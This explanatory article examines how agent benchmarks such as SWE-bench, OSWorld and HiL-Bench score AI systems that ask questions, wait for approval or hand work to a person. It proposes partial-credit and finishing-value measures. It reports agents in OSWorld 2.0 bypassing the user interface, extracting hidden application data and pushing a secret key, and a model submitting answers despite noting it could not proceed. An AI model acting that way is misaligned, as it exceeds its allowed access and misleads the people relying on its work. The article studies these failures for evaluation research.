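# Agent benchmarks that cannot score AI systems working with a person

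## What agent benchmarks score, and what a bounded system is

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. At each step it opens files, runs commands or clicks through web pages, then looks at the result and picks its next action. Researchers score agents on an agent benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an environment to act in and a grader. The harness is the software that runs an agent on the benchmark, supplies its tools, enforces the limits and records the result.

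Most agent benchmarks use autonomous runs, in which no person contributes anything after the start. In daily use, many AI products instead wait for permission, ask questions, or do part of a job and leave the rest to the person who assigned it. How a benchmark score applies to these products depends on what happens between the start of a run and when it is scored.

### One run, from issue to verdict

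Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built *SWE-bench* (2023), a software repair benchmark, from ordinary maintenance work on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set of 500 tasks, selected after 93 professional developers screened 1,699 of the originals for vague issues and unfair tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

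One task that passed this screening concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashes on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before assigning it a value.

1. The harness starts a container, a sealed-off software environment, holding the SymPy code as it stood before the real fix.
2. The agent receives the text of the issue and the codebase. It does not see the tests, and it does not see the discussion in which the maintainers worked out their own fix.
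3. The agent works. Typically it searches for the function, reads the code around it, reproduces the crash and edits some lines.
4. The agent submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change.
5. The harness applies the patch to the old code, adds the maintainers' tests and runs them. Some of these tests failed before the real fix. Here they check that `kernS` now returns the right expression. Others passed all along, and they show whether the agent broke something elsewhere.
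6. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. If one fails, it does not.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. To resolve a task, a patch must make every specified failing test pass without breaking the tests that guard existing behaviour. Most tasks have only one failing test, though a few very large cases raise the average to 9.1. The median number of tests guarding existing behaviour is 51. This method is called end-to-end success, or all-or-nothing scoring. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that it counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an attempt with no valid patch the same.

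Other agent benchmarks use different environments but keep the same structure. In OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, the agent gets an instruction and a virtual machine in a prepared state, and a script inspects the machine at the end. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), an episode stops on completion, on a crash, or when it reaches a fixed step limit. WebArena puts the agent on self-contained websites and then checks its answer, the page address and the state of the site. Many newer benchmarks record everything the agent did, but when Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) mapped a representative set of them in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, they found that most still reduce the record to whether the final state was right.

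### Systems that leave something to a person

A bounded system is an AI system designed to act only within set limits and to leave some decisions or steps to a person. These limits take several forms, and each applies at a different point in the run described above.

Some systems propose actions and wait for approval. A coding agent of this type shows the programmer a proposed command or code change and does nothing until the programmer responds. In an autonomous run nobody responds, so the agent stalls until its budget runs out. The tester can prevent this by setting the harness to approve everything, but then the benchmark scores a different system from the one customers use.

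Other systems ask when information is missing. One task in the original SWE-bench comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing something. This could be a bug or a deliberate choice, and a maintainer could have said which in one line. The hidden test, however, passes only if the code issues a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI called the task nearly impossible under these conditions and designed its screening to remove tasks with such faults. The example still shows the problem for a system built to ask, which would be right to ask here but has nobody to answer it.

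*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline task in which an agent has to both ask for missing information and get approval. A passenger wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later, but the opening request doesn't mention the cabin. An agent set to full automation didn't ask about the cabin, kept the original business class, changed the booking without authorisation, and failed. With a person available as an equal partner, the agent asked about the cabin, showed the flights it had found, got permission, and passed. The case is an illustration in an overview diagram, so it isn't statistical evidence.

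A bounded system may also do its own part and give the rest back. The point at which it stops and passes on its unfinished work is a handover. For example, an agent might find the faulty line in SymPy, write a small test that reproduces the crash, and leave the repair to a maintainer who knows the library's conventions. Most of the work might already be done by then, but the agent would get no credit on SWE-bench because it submitted no valid patch.

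*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks, provides some evidence for why someone would build such limits into a capable agent. In 216 runs by two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents went around the interface a user would see in about a third of the tasks, and in about 14% they extracted hidden application data. In one case an agent pushed code to a repository together with a secret access key. When they got stuck, these agents tended to force their way through where a careful human assistant would have stopped to ask. The limits are meant to prevent this kind of behavior, though these runs don't prove that a bounded version would have finished more work or even caused less damage.

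### Autonomy as a design choice

It is tempting to treat autonomy as something that simply grows with ability, so that a system which keeps asking its user must be a weaker system. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue against this. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they point out that developers can vary it while everything else stays fixed. To make the point they take one agent, with one model, one set of tools and one request (help me understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and sketch five versions of it. The versions differ in the role that the user plays:

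- Operator: the user plans and runs the work, and the agent helps when called on, for instance with search queries or code completions.
- Collaborator: user and agent draw up a plan and divide it between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work and comes to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but cannot step in directly.
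- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is blocked, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

The forms of bounded system match the middle of this list fairly well. A system that waits for permission has an approver, one that asks has a consultant, and one that hands work back has a collaborator. In an autonomous run, every system has only an observer, whatever role its developers intended. Feng and colleagues place SWE-agent, a well-known software-repair agent, at the approver level, but it has no approver in an autonomous run.

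A benchmark score belongs to a whole system, so it can't be read as a measurement of the model alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with an early retrieval-based set-up, and 28.3% with a better one. This comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy, because the set-ups differed more in engineering than in how much they left to a person.

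Autonomy and capability can be separated only partly, though. Feng and colleagues grant that capability influences autonomy, and they name unreliability on certain tasks as one reason to prefer the collaborator design. A developer who knows that the model fails at the last step may leave that step to a person. The product is then both bounded by design and weak at the task, so a low score is partly deserved. Asking well is also a skill, and a system built to involve people is not necessarily good at it. On the six tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that call for a question to the user, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, although with so few tasks that ranking could easily flip. Feng and colleagues therefore want to measure autonomy on its own, in an assisted evaluation where a user stands by to help.

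### What the rules allow

The table shows how six benchmarks handle a person's contribution. Partial credit means a score between zero and one for a task the system did not fully complete. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person. The SWE-bench Verified row draws on Jimenez and colleagues and on OpenAI, and both OSWorld rows draw on *OSWorld 2.0*. The description of WebArena's grading rules comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the table comes from Wu and colleagues, including their comparison of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with their own benchmark.

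| Benchmark | May a person contribute during the run? | Is there partial credit? | What becomes of a handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | No, every test must pass | Failure, the same as an empty submission |
| WebArena | No | No, one pass-or-fail verdict | Failure, unless the answer and the site already satisfy the checks |
| OSWorld (original) | No | No, pass or fail | Failure, unless the machine is already in the required state |
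| OSWorld 2.0 | Only by answering questions, through a simulated user | Yes, beside a strict pass-or-fail score; 27.25 checkpoints per task on average | Failure on the strict score, credit for checkpoints already met |
| τ²-bench | Yes, a simulated user answers and can also act | Process measures beside the outcome | The user can carry out steps in the same environment |
| HAS-Bench | Yes, at levels from none to human-driven | Process measures beside the outcome | The person can take over an action; interaction cost appears as a separate measure |

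The top half of the table is the usual case. Wu and colleagues observe that general agent benchmarks treat the user as a static task provider, who gives an instruction and then takes no further part. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) found that most evaluations in data science test either an assistant that follows a person's steps or an agent that works entirely alone, and few test anything in between. OSWorld 2.0 allows some interaction, but its simulated user only answers questions and cannot pick up unfinished work.

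Most of these benchmarks remained in use in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training, and recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. But *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), from August, still reports its main results on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Agents have little room to improve on the original OSWorld. By July, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), leading agents exceeded 85% on its verified version, compared with 72.36% for people in the first evaluation. *cua-speedrun* (2026), from September, still uses it alongside OSWorld 2.0 to compare agents by speed and cost. On OSWorld 2.0, the best strict result in the original paper was 20.6%, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% for its largest model. The evidence that WebArena is still in use is weaker, since Dong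 and colleagues re-examined existing runs and made no new ones. GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, are both part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a shared harness that Lassiter and Bent describe in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

The rule against human help has a sensible purpose. OpenAI worked on SWE-bench to track how well models act autonomously, as part of its programme for monitoring dangerous capabilities, and help from an engineer would spoil that measurement. Using the same score to choose between two designs causes problems.

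Suppose an autonomous agent resolves 55 tasks out of 100 and a bounded system resolves 40. The bounded system probably wasn't good enough to complete some of the 60 tasks it failed. On others, it may have been waiting for approval, asked a sensible question, or done most of the repair and stopped where its developers told it to. A few of the verdicts may also be wrong. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures from five web and desktop benchmarks and judged 15.3% of them mistaken, because the grader had rejected a valid result or the task was impossible. They sampled no passes, so the rate of undeserved successes is unknown. The results file records all 60 of the bounded system's failures the same way, so readers can't tell from the lower score alone whether the system is less capable.

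## Runs in which nobody can be asked

A bounded system's performance in an autonomous run depends largely on what the harness does when the system addresses a person, since no one is there to answer. The harness may leave the message unanswered until the step limit runs out, send an automatic reply, treat every request as approved, or end the run and grade whatever exists at that point.

### What the harness does with a message

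OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, a guide to running benchmarks on an open-source platform for coding agents, shows how an automatic reply works. When the agent issues a command, the software runs it and returns the output. When the agent sends a message instead, the harness calls a short function that stands in for the user. In the guide's SWE-bench example, this function replies to any message with the same instruction to continue with whatever approach the agent thinks suitable, and adds, in capitals, "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". After repeated messages, the reply also includes the command for giving up.

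A copy of OpenHands code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, includes a similar reply that tells web agents not to talk to the user until they have finished. OpenHands has since moved its evaluations to a separate repository, so current runs may use different wording.

According to OpenHands, the fixed reply keeps behaviour consistent across runs and stops an agent from getting stuck waiting for input. Xuan and colleagues want more interactive evaluation, but they still defend fixed tasks because such tasks make results comparable and repeatable. They warn against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. A live helper would also make scores hard to interpret. Someone who knows the codebase could give away the fix in an answer, and two laboratories with different helpers could not compare their results.

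These are good reasons to keep people out of a test of autonomy, but weaker reasons to give the agent no answers at all, because a harness can store answers in advance and release them when the agent asks. Some newer benchmarks do this, and customer-service benchmarks such as τ²-bench use a simulated user.

The fixed reply affects each form of bounded system differently. For example, a system built to ask, working on the scikit-learn issue about the ignored `copy` argument, uses one of its steps to ask whether the behaviour is deliberate, but the reply doesn't mention `copy`. It can ask again and get the same text, or it can guess. If it guesses wrong, it fails the task despite doing what its designers wanted, and if it guesses right, it gets the same score as a system that never noticed the ambiguity.

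A system that waits for permission might ask to run a certain command and get a reply to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable. It could reasonably take this as a yes, although nobody has looked at the command.

Testers can also approve an agent's tools before the run starts. An evaluation guide on Hugging Face shows how to benchmark Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without an interactive interface. Its example lists the permitted tools, including Bash, which lets the agent run shell commands. No person checks those commands during the run. A harmful command that a reviewer would have stopped affects the score only if it also breaks a test.

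This harness also treats a handover as an ordinary message. When an agent tries to leave the SymPy repair to a maintainer, the harness replies with an instruction to continue. If the agent complies, it attempts the step that its designers reserved for a person. If it keeps to its limits, it eventually exits and the task fails. So when the underlying model can do the repair, a system that abandons its limits when told to continue will outscore one that keeps them.

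### Tasks that leave nothing to ask

If nobody can clarify a task, a fair description must contain everything the agent needs, and a program must be able to recognise a correct result. This limits which tasks a benchmark can include. The maintainers of SWE-bench describe tasks in the Verified subset as solvable from the information available, and the 2024 screening shows how many tasks did not meet that standard.

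OpenAI had three developers rate each task on a scale from 0 to 3 and used the most severe rating. A rating of 2 or more for a vague description or an unfair test was enough to remove the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Some tasks had both problems and a few had others, so the filter removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI says the filter was probably too strict, since one developer's rating could remove a task.

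The filter seems to have worked as a repair to a closed test. GPT-4o's score with the best set-up rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the Verified set. Scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, as one would expect if the filter mainly removed impossible tasks.

But the projects had resolved every discarded issue. Their maintainers could discuss what a vague report meant and agree on a fix. In ordinary work, a vague report is a reason to ask questions, so the filter removed many of the tasks where asking would have most helped a system built to do it.

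The screening also removed long tasks at a higher rate. By the developers' estimates, 77.8% of the 1,699 original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer ones. Only 45 of these are in the Verified set, although OpenAI kept as many as it could. About one in eight of the longer tasks therefore survived the screening, compared with more than a third of the shorter ones. The difference is due to unfair tests as well as vague descriptions.

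The screening missed some faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for functions that the task description did not mention. Since the audit left out tasks that o3 solved consistently, these rates don't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

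One audited model, GPT-5.2, got past such a gap without asking anyone. The tests for a task from Django, a web framework, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found evidence that models which have seen a problem in training are more likely to pass its underspecified tests. A model in a closed run can thus fill in a missing requirement from a published solution it saw in training, but a system that asks about the requirement gets no answer.

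The same concern about context applies outside SWE-bench. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents on issues from real repositories and asked whether the issues contained enough information for an agent working alone.

Even a careful user may not be able to describe a task fully at the start. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing web tasks over 400 sessions with an agent they could pause or override. Participants said they often left out preferences, such as a toothpaste brand, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. They also stepped in to correct wrong clicks, break loops and deal with captchas. Some then gave control back, while others finished the task themselves.

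People performed an average of 1.6 of 8.7 steps per task on ten assigned tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on tasks they chose themselves. The group was small, and these counts don't show how many tasks would have failed without the help, but they show that people contributed things the initial instructions hadn't covered.

### What an answer is worth

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reversed OpenAI's filtering to measure how missing information affects agents' performance. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as vague summaries that kept the technical terms but left out most of the detail. They tested six models under three conditions. In the first, the agent received the full issue. In the second, it received only the summary and had no one to ask. In the third, it received the summary and could question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played this user,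 answering from the full issue, some developer comments and a list of the files to change, and otherwise replying that it didn't have the information.

All six models resolved significantly more issues when they could get answers, up to 74% more. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The answers restored most of the lost performance for the stronger models, but every model still did significantly better with the full issue.

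The prompt told the agents that the user was holding back helpful details and instructed them to ask, so this experiment does not show that they would have asked by themselves. Even with these instructions, Qwen 3 Coder needed a separate opening phase in which it could output only questions. The summaries were also vaguer than most naturally vague issues, which contain more error messages and code, so the losses in ordinary use are probably smaller.

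In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. With a neutral prompt that invited questions if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81% and Claude Haiku 3.5 on 97%, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything.

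Encouraging the models more strongly to ask questions helped some and made others worse. The share of vague issues on which Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing fell to 18%, and it asked needless questions about only 3% of the full issues. Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything, including 93% of the full issues. DeepSeek-V2 went from asking nothing on 31% of the vague issues to asking nothing on 94%. Qwen 3 Coder still did not ask questions.

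Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 perform about equally well on the ordinary SWE-bench, so their scores did not reflect this difference. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that Qwen rigidly follows a non-interactive SWE-bench routine. Training on similar tasks might explain this, but they did not test the cause. In one vague task about two-digit years, Qwen used internet standards to guess the intended rule and was right. Such guesses work well in a closed run, but a user whose project followed a different convention would have received the wrong code.

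### Whether agents know when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks that test whether an agent asks for missing information. Half are software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and half require queries in SQL, a database language. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop has to be. The agent usually has to start work before it can notice a gap. It can then ask a tool that stands in for a colleague. The tool uses a language model to check whether the question matches one of the planted gaps. If it does, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

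This gives every system access to the same answers without a live helper, but somebody has to prepare and check those answers. Each task went through five or six rounds of human review.

The benchmark scores questions as well as results. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a planted gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Trinh and colleagues combine them as follows:

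Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises an agent that asks about everything. In a task with five gaps, an agent that resolves four of them with 50 questions has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table below gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask. Recall comes from the second set of runs.

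| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL recall | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

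Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgment holds these agents back more than ability does. The full-information results support this, but the drop in pass rates makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because an agent can't pass a task until it has resolved every gap. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps has only a 13% chance of resolving all four in one attempt, and about a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The two best models achieved close to that 34% on SQL. Their recall of around 60% is a fairer measure of how well they ask. On the software tasks, no model resolved even 40% of the gaps.

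The researchers also chose tasks that models almost never pass without asking, so the results don't measure how often ordinary work contains gaps like these. The tool treats any question outside its list as irrelevant, although a real colleague might find some of those questions useful.

In 45% of what the researchers classed as Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures on SQL, the agent noted in its reasoning that it could not proceed but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often acted confidently on a wrong belief and did not identify a need to ask.

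The results could partly reflect the basic harness that Trinh and colleagues used, so *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with commercial coding agents that have their own question tools. The agents rarely used these tools. In some cases, the product's built-in instructions discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code passed 3%.

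The researchers then added a custom question tool and firm instructions to ask. Codex rose to 53% and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. Claude Code rose only to 15%, and it responded more to a rule against inferring missing answers from the codebase than to instructions to ask. All the agents still performed well below their level with full information.

Codex improved while its model stayed the same, which shows how much a harness's instructions about asking can matter. The automatic reply in OpenHands instead tells the model not to ask. This does little harm where the task description is complete, so it suits SWE-bench's filtered tasks. On work with real gaps in the description, the same instruction could make a system guess when it would otherwise ask.

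Training can also improve this skill. For *HiL-Bench*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a gap in the task's information, a penalty of 0.1 for each question that missed the gaps or repeated one already resolved, and a further reward for covering more of the gaps. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, failure to ask seems to result at least partly from training. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) goes beyond single questions and has agents resolve software problems through a conversation with a simulated user.

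### Users who change their minds

People may also speak up without being asked, when they notice a mistake or remember a requirement halfway through. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, a human-checked selection of WebArena tasks. They first gave the agent a rewritten request that was incomplete, incorrect or included unwanted conditions. A message from the user then added a requirement, corrected the request or withdrew a condition. By default, the message arrived 60% of the way through the sequence of actions the agent had taken in an earlier, uninterrupted run.

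In the comparison runs, agents never received the message, but the grader still checked their results against the final request. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks with it and 13% without it. With the message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38%, and three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Corrections mattered more, since most models completed almost none of the tasks without them. Messages that withdrew a condition mattered less, because agents could often satisfy the final request without them.

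Most agents that succeeded after an added requirement did so within about ten actions. The message hardly changed the number of actions, but it often led the agent to write more. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced about 1,700 extra tokens (short units of text) per task, and about 2,600 extra on the tasks it failed both with and without the message. The message rarely did harm. For Opus, it turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure.

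The gains are large partly because Zou and colleagues designed every message to be correct and necessary. Real users sometimes interrupt with bad advice or repeat what the agent already knows. The comparison also can't show whether an agent failed because it handled the interruption badly or because the task was hard, since the uninterrupted agent never had the full request. The standard WebArena gives the whole request at the start, so an agent that would ignore a correction doesn't score lower for it.

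A user who shares a workspace with an agent can also make the correction directly. *SWE-Touch*, a software benchmark from August 2026, covers this case with users who edit the code while the agent is working on it.

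## Credit only for finished tasks

End-to-end success requires every step of a task to be right. A user's correction, or the work an agent got right before it stopped, raises the score only if the finished task passes every check. Small error rates at each step add up quickly, and the score doesn't measure how much work a failed run would save the person who takes it over.

### Ten steps at 95%

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes a ten-step task in 0.95^10 of its runs, or about 60%. If a person checks the work once, after step five, and repairs any errors so far, only the last five steps can cause a failure, so the success rate rises to 0.95^5, or about 77%. The person finds something to repair in fewer than one run in four.

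A system built to pause for a person's check after step five scores 60% in an autonomous run if the harness prompts it to continue, and zero if it keeps waiting. The 60% doesn't show how much the check would add. An agent that never errs in the first five steps and gets each of the last five right 90.25% of the time also scores 60%, but a person who checks its work after step five will find nothing to fix.

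The example assumes that the person never misses an error. If they catch and repair the errors in only 70% of the faulty runs, the success rate is about 72%. The example also assumes that errors are independent, which is less realistic. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. If the 27 or so checkpoints in a task were independent and equally hard, an agent that met 54.8% of them would complete almost no tasks. Its errors must therefore cluster, with none in some tasks and many in others.

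Completion rates still fall as tasks get longer, as expected when every part of a task must succeed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one.

### Formulas for partial credit

Benchmarks could instead give credit for the parts of a task that are right, but the score would depend heavily on which parts count. On a typical SWE-bench task, 51 of the 52 tests pass from the start, so if the score were the share of tests passed, an agent that submitted nothing would earn about 98%.

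Checkpoints avoid this by covering only things the agent has to bring about. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software firm with 175 tasks and gave each task a list of checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one task, the agent has to copy the code of a database called JanusGraph, build it and start a server, and each of these is a checkpoint. Some checkpoints even reward asking for help. A finance task includes one for contacting the right finance director about ambiguous questions. The score for a task is:

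Partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns nine of a task's ten points gets a score of 0.45, and the tenth point raises it to 1. Xu and colleagues intended this jump to be a strong incentive to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. If all tasks count equally, it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it didn't complete.

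Other benchmarks use rubrics. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 fairly simple jobs from Upwork, the freelance marketplace that employs the researchers. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completes a job if it meets all the critical and important criteria. Its rubric score is the share of all criteria it meets, so a submission can fail by missing a single critical criterion and still have a high rubric score. After one round of expert feedback, agents completed 18% to 23% of the jobs they had failed, which suggests that some of those failures were close to acceptable.

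*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web research, divides each checkpoint into smaller evaluation steps. It reports end-to-end success and three partial measures, which group these steps in different ways. *AgencyBench* (2026) uses pass or fail, but with a lower threshold. It grades each result from 0 to 10 and passes anything that reaches 60%.

The score depends greatly on the formula. Suppose a task has two checkpoints. The first has two evaluation steps, and the agent gets both right. The second has eight, and the agent gets six right. The table shows the run's score under each formula, counting one point per step.

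| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success | Two steps are wrong | 0 |
| Partial score, Xu and colleagues | 0.5 × 8/10 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.40 |
| Fully correct checkpoints, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Share of all steps, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Average share within each checkpoint, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* | (2/2 + 6/8) / 2 | 0.875 |
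| 60% threshold, *AgencyBench* | 8 out of 10 | Pass |

The rubric score in UpBench would also be 0.80, and whether the job counted as complete would depend on which two criteria the agent missed.

### How far the readings diverge

*OSWorld 2.0* reports both a pass-or-fail score and a partial score because pass or fail alone was too coarse for long workflows. The partial score checks the machine's final state against every checkpoint, in any order, and adds no bonus for completing the task.

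The two scores rank some agents differently. With several actions allowed per step, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 led on partial credit, 49.5% to 48.9%. That 0.6-point lead is too small to mean much, though Claude Opus 4.7's completion lead is also only five or six tasks out of 108. Applying TheAgentCompany's formula to these averages puts Claude Opus 4.7 ahead again, 33.6% to 31.3%. Someone who plans to finish the agent's work anyway might reasonably see the two as equals, and GPT-5.5 cost about $8 less per task.

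More computation mostly increased partial credit. The best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored around five points higher on partial credit. All the strong agents earned between 41% and 55% partial credit, while their completion rates ranged from 8% to 21%.

These results come from the June 2026 release of the benchmark, and later partial scores are not comparable with them. For example, *RSIAgent* (2026) uses an August release and reports only the 82 tasks that run offline. It also counts one task as zero because the set-up failed.

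The UK AI Security Institute counts the steps an agent completes on a cyber range, a simulated network for it to attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the range's 32 steps. Under an end-to-end score, every run that stopped before the last step would get zero. However, the average doesn't show how much the runs varied, since it would be 16 if every run completed half the steps, but also if half the runs completed every step and the rest completed none.

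### What is left for the person who finishes

Checkpoint credit measures how much of the required result is in place, which can be a poor guide to how long the person who takes over will need to finish the task. In the SymPy handover, for example, the agent has fixed nothing but may have saved the maintainer the slowest part of the job. An agent that completes nine steps of a spreadsheet after getting the first step wrong might leave work that takes longer to correct than to redo.

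The type of error also affects how much work is left for a person. A person may be able to fix a skipped final check in minutes, but may have to start over if the plan was wrong. When Dong and colleagues sorted 122 genuine failures of web and desktop agents by cause, mistakes in planning and in checking results outnumbered mistakes in carrying out actions.

Finishing value measures the remaining work directly:

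Finishing value = 1 − (time to finish from the handover / time to do the task from scratch)

Suppose a task takes a person four hours from scratch, and a system leaves it unfinished. A binary scorer records zero however much work remains. If 30 minutes of work remain, the finishing value is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. If the system's output takes five hours to repair, the finishing value is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, and the person would have finished an hour sooner without it.

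The time to finish has to include reading and checking what the system did, and the finished work has to be of the same quality. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows why with a thought experiment. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand, and the draft contains two wrong figures. One analyst checks it against the sources and fixes both figures, finishing in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and passes it on after six minutes. Measured by time alone, the draft has a finishing value of 0.62 for the careful analyst and 0.93 for the careless one. Lijo therefore wants any study of time saved to include a blind audit of the final work and to report the extra errors that got through alongside the minutes saved.

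Averaging finishing values can also mislead. Suppose a system saves a person three and a half hours on the four-hour task, but on a ten-minute task the person spends 20 minutes repairing its work. The second finishing value is −1, so the average of the two is slightly negative, even though the person has spent 50 minutes on work that would have taken 250, a saving of 80%. Lijo recommends comparing total times, because managers usually want to know what share of the hours they saved.

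### Review and redo in GDPval

GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, comes with an estimate of how long work takes when an expert reviews an AI draft first. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, assume that the expert does the whole task personally if the draft isn't good enough. For a single attempt, their formula is:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time for review, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the share of drafts that graders rated better than a human expert's version. Across 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert would therefore be 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the expert would be 0.87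 times as fast.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough. GPT-5 then reaches 1.39 and GPT-4o drops to 0.46. They acknowledge that this scenario underestimates the models, since a person would adjust the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

Neither version gives credit for parts of a draft that can be reused. A rejected draft adds the full 404 minutes to the review time, even if its only problem is one bad table. An average accepted draft has a finishing value of 0.73 and an average rejected one has −0.27, with no intermediate value for a partly usable draft.

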